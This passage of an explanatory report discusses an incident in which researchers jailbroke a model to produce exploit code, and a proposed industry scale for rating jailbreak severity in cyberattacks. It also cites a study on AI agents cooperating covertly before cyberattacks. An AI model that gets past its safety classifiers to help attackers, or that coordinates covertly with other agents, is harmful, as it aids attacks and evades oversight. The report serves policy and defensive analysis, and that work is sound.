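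The company's two accounts of the incident also differ. The 12 June statement described a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. The 30 June statement also mentioned the demonstration code. Anthropic lists developing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable's classifiers should block, so by its own categories one of the answers seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. Yet if a much weaker model can write the same code, the answer gave an attacker no advantage. How serious the failure looks therefore depends on whether it is judged by the kind of task the model performed or by how much its answer would help an attacker.

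Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeated the Amazon researchers' work might therefore get the same findings from the older model. That would be consistent with Anthropic's view that the findings were harmless, but it would also mean that the repair added false alarms while giving little protection against those particular answers. The classifier is more useful if it stops the same technique from producing something that Opus could not have found.

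### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common standard for deciding which jailbreaks developers should fix first and when governments should intervene. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To choose a level, reviewers score the jailbreak on four axes.

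| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target |
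| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The axes also separate skill in hacking, which falls under capability gain, from skill in using language models, which falls under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert hacking advice but require expert prompting.

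Unreliable answers reduce how much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise to pick out those three, and that expertise is much of what the model was supposed to provide.

Reviewers add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The one exception is that if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

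Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another known weakness. This rule stops a company from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to lower it. But the company can still choose a low score for capability gain, which has much more effect because a zero there ends the process.

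### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a small piece of software that a great many other programs used to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time. The capability gain would have been high, because the attacker could have broken into a vast number of systems in a way that even experts could not.

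The other axes could still have kept the total low. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth. If a specialist had spent months developing it and told nobody, it would also have scored zero for discoverability. But reviewers could have raised the level anyway, because a newly found critical flaw in widely used software is one of the reasons for doing so.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it. The jailbreak adds no capability, so it is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try. The model behaved the same way in both cases, but attackers can now get the same help elsewhere.

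Unlike CJS, which measures how much a model helps someone looking for flaws, the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures the danger of a software flaw itself. It gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 that reflects how an attacker could exploit it and what damage would follow. Log4Shell's base score is still 10, because an unrepaired server is as easy to break into as it was in 2021.

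By the same reasoning, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That score is reasonable on those facts. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that this jailbreak was minor, and the scale begins with the company's strongest argument, so it was likely to produce a low rating. It is somewhat reassuring that Amazon helped draft the scale, since its researchers had reported the problem.

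### Problems with the draft

The score depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300 in FAR.AI's tests. If reviewers count what those models can do once jailbroken, the least protected model sets the baseline, and a jailbreak of a better-protected rival may score near zero. If reviewers leave it out, they may exaggerate what the attacker gains. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources", which doesn't make clear whether jailbroken models are included.

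A moving baseline can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If several companies release models of similar ability in the same month, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others offer, so each company can truthfully report a small capability gain. Attackers may still be able to do far more than they could a year earlier. A small gain is a good reason not to withdraw one model while its rivals stay online, but it doesn't show that the models as a group are safe.

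The draft also gives more weight to help for experts than to help for beginners. That makes sense for rare, catastrophic attacks, which a beginner is unlikely to manage even with good advice. It fits the Talos records less well. The denial-of-service operator got software that any competent programmer could have written, so the capability gain would probably be modest, but if thousands of similar operators each got the same help, the combined damage could be large.

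One drawback of adding the four scores is that a less worrying jailbreak can get a higher total. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A famous trick that provides slightly better help than a search engine might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. A secret technique that provides expert help with many kinds of attack might score 4 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 8. The first is more likely to be used tomorrow, but most people would worry more about the second. Reviewers could raise the second one's level, but they would then be relying on their judgement rather than on the calculation.

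If the secret technique leaked, its discoverability score could rise from 0 to 4, raising its total from 8 to 12. The higher score would be accurate in that a public technique is more dangerous. But a finder's silence also makes a jailbreak look less severe, and the bounty programmes require that silence. An outsider comparing scores would need to know how much of a low score reflects the technique's secrecy rather than its weakness.

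The scale covers only cyberattacks, and its central comparison would be harder to make for biological weapons. A tester can give eight models the same piece of code and see which ones find the flaw, but can't safely try out their instructions for making a pathogen.

### Who decides

Before the CJS scale, a developer mostly decided for itself how serious a jailbreak was, and the person who reported it could do little to change that decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI has a mixed experience with developers, who listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

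A common scale would clarify these disputes without ending them. For instance, FAR.AI and a developer could agree on a jailbreak's breadth and find that they disagree only about whether other tools can do the same, which they could then test. But under the current draft, no outside body settles any remaining disagreement, and Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide its own response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to disable power grids or banks, the company says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

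Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, and two later systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization helps an organisation decide what to do about a flaw based on its circumstances. Security teams adopted these partly because a severity score alone didn't tell them which of thousands of flaws to fix first. The CJS draft combines all three jobs. It rates the possible damage, includes two axes that resemble a forecast of use, and guides the developer's response. A single number is easier to communicate, but two people can arrive at the same number for very different reasons.

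In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared industry rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, says it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

The Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had already worked on Anthropic's draft, so the Forum mainly adds a body that also includes OpenAI and Meta. The list did not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese companies that release the strongest open-weight models.

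Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by the Forum's members in March 2025, under which they exchange information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. With such ratings, a company that learned of a severe jailbreak could warn the others in terms they all understood. That would partly address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that a warning to one developer may never reach the next, though only for developers in the Forum. It would not give outside researchers a say in the rating.

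Governments judge jailbreaks by their own methods and can enforce their decisions, as the order of 12 June showed, but they are less open about their standards. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but was not releasing it publicly. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a precise list of what alarms officials could help an attacker. But a developer that can't see the threshold can't tell in advance whether it will lose the right to sell its model over a particular jailbreak, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.
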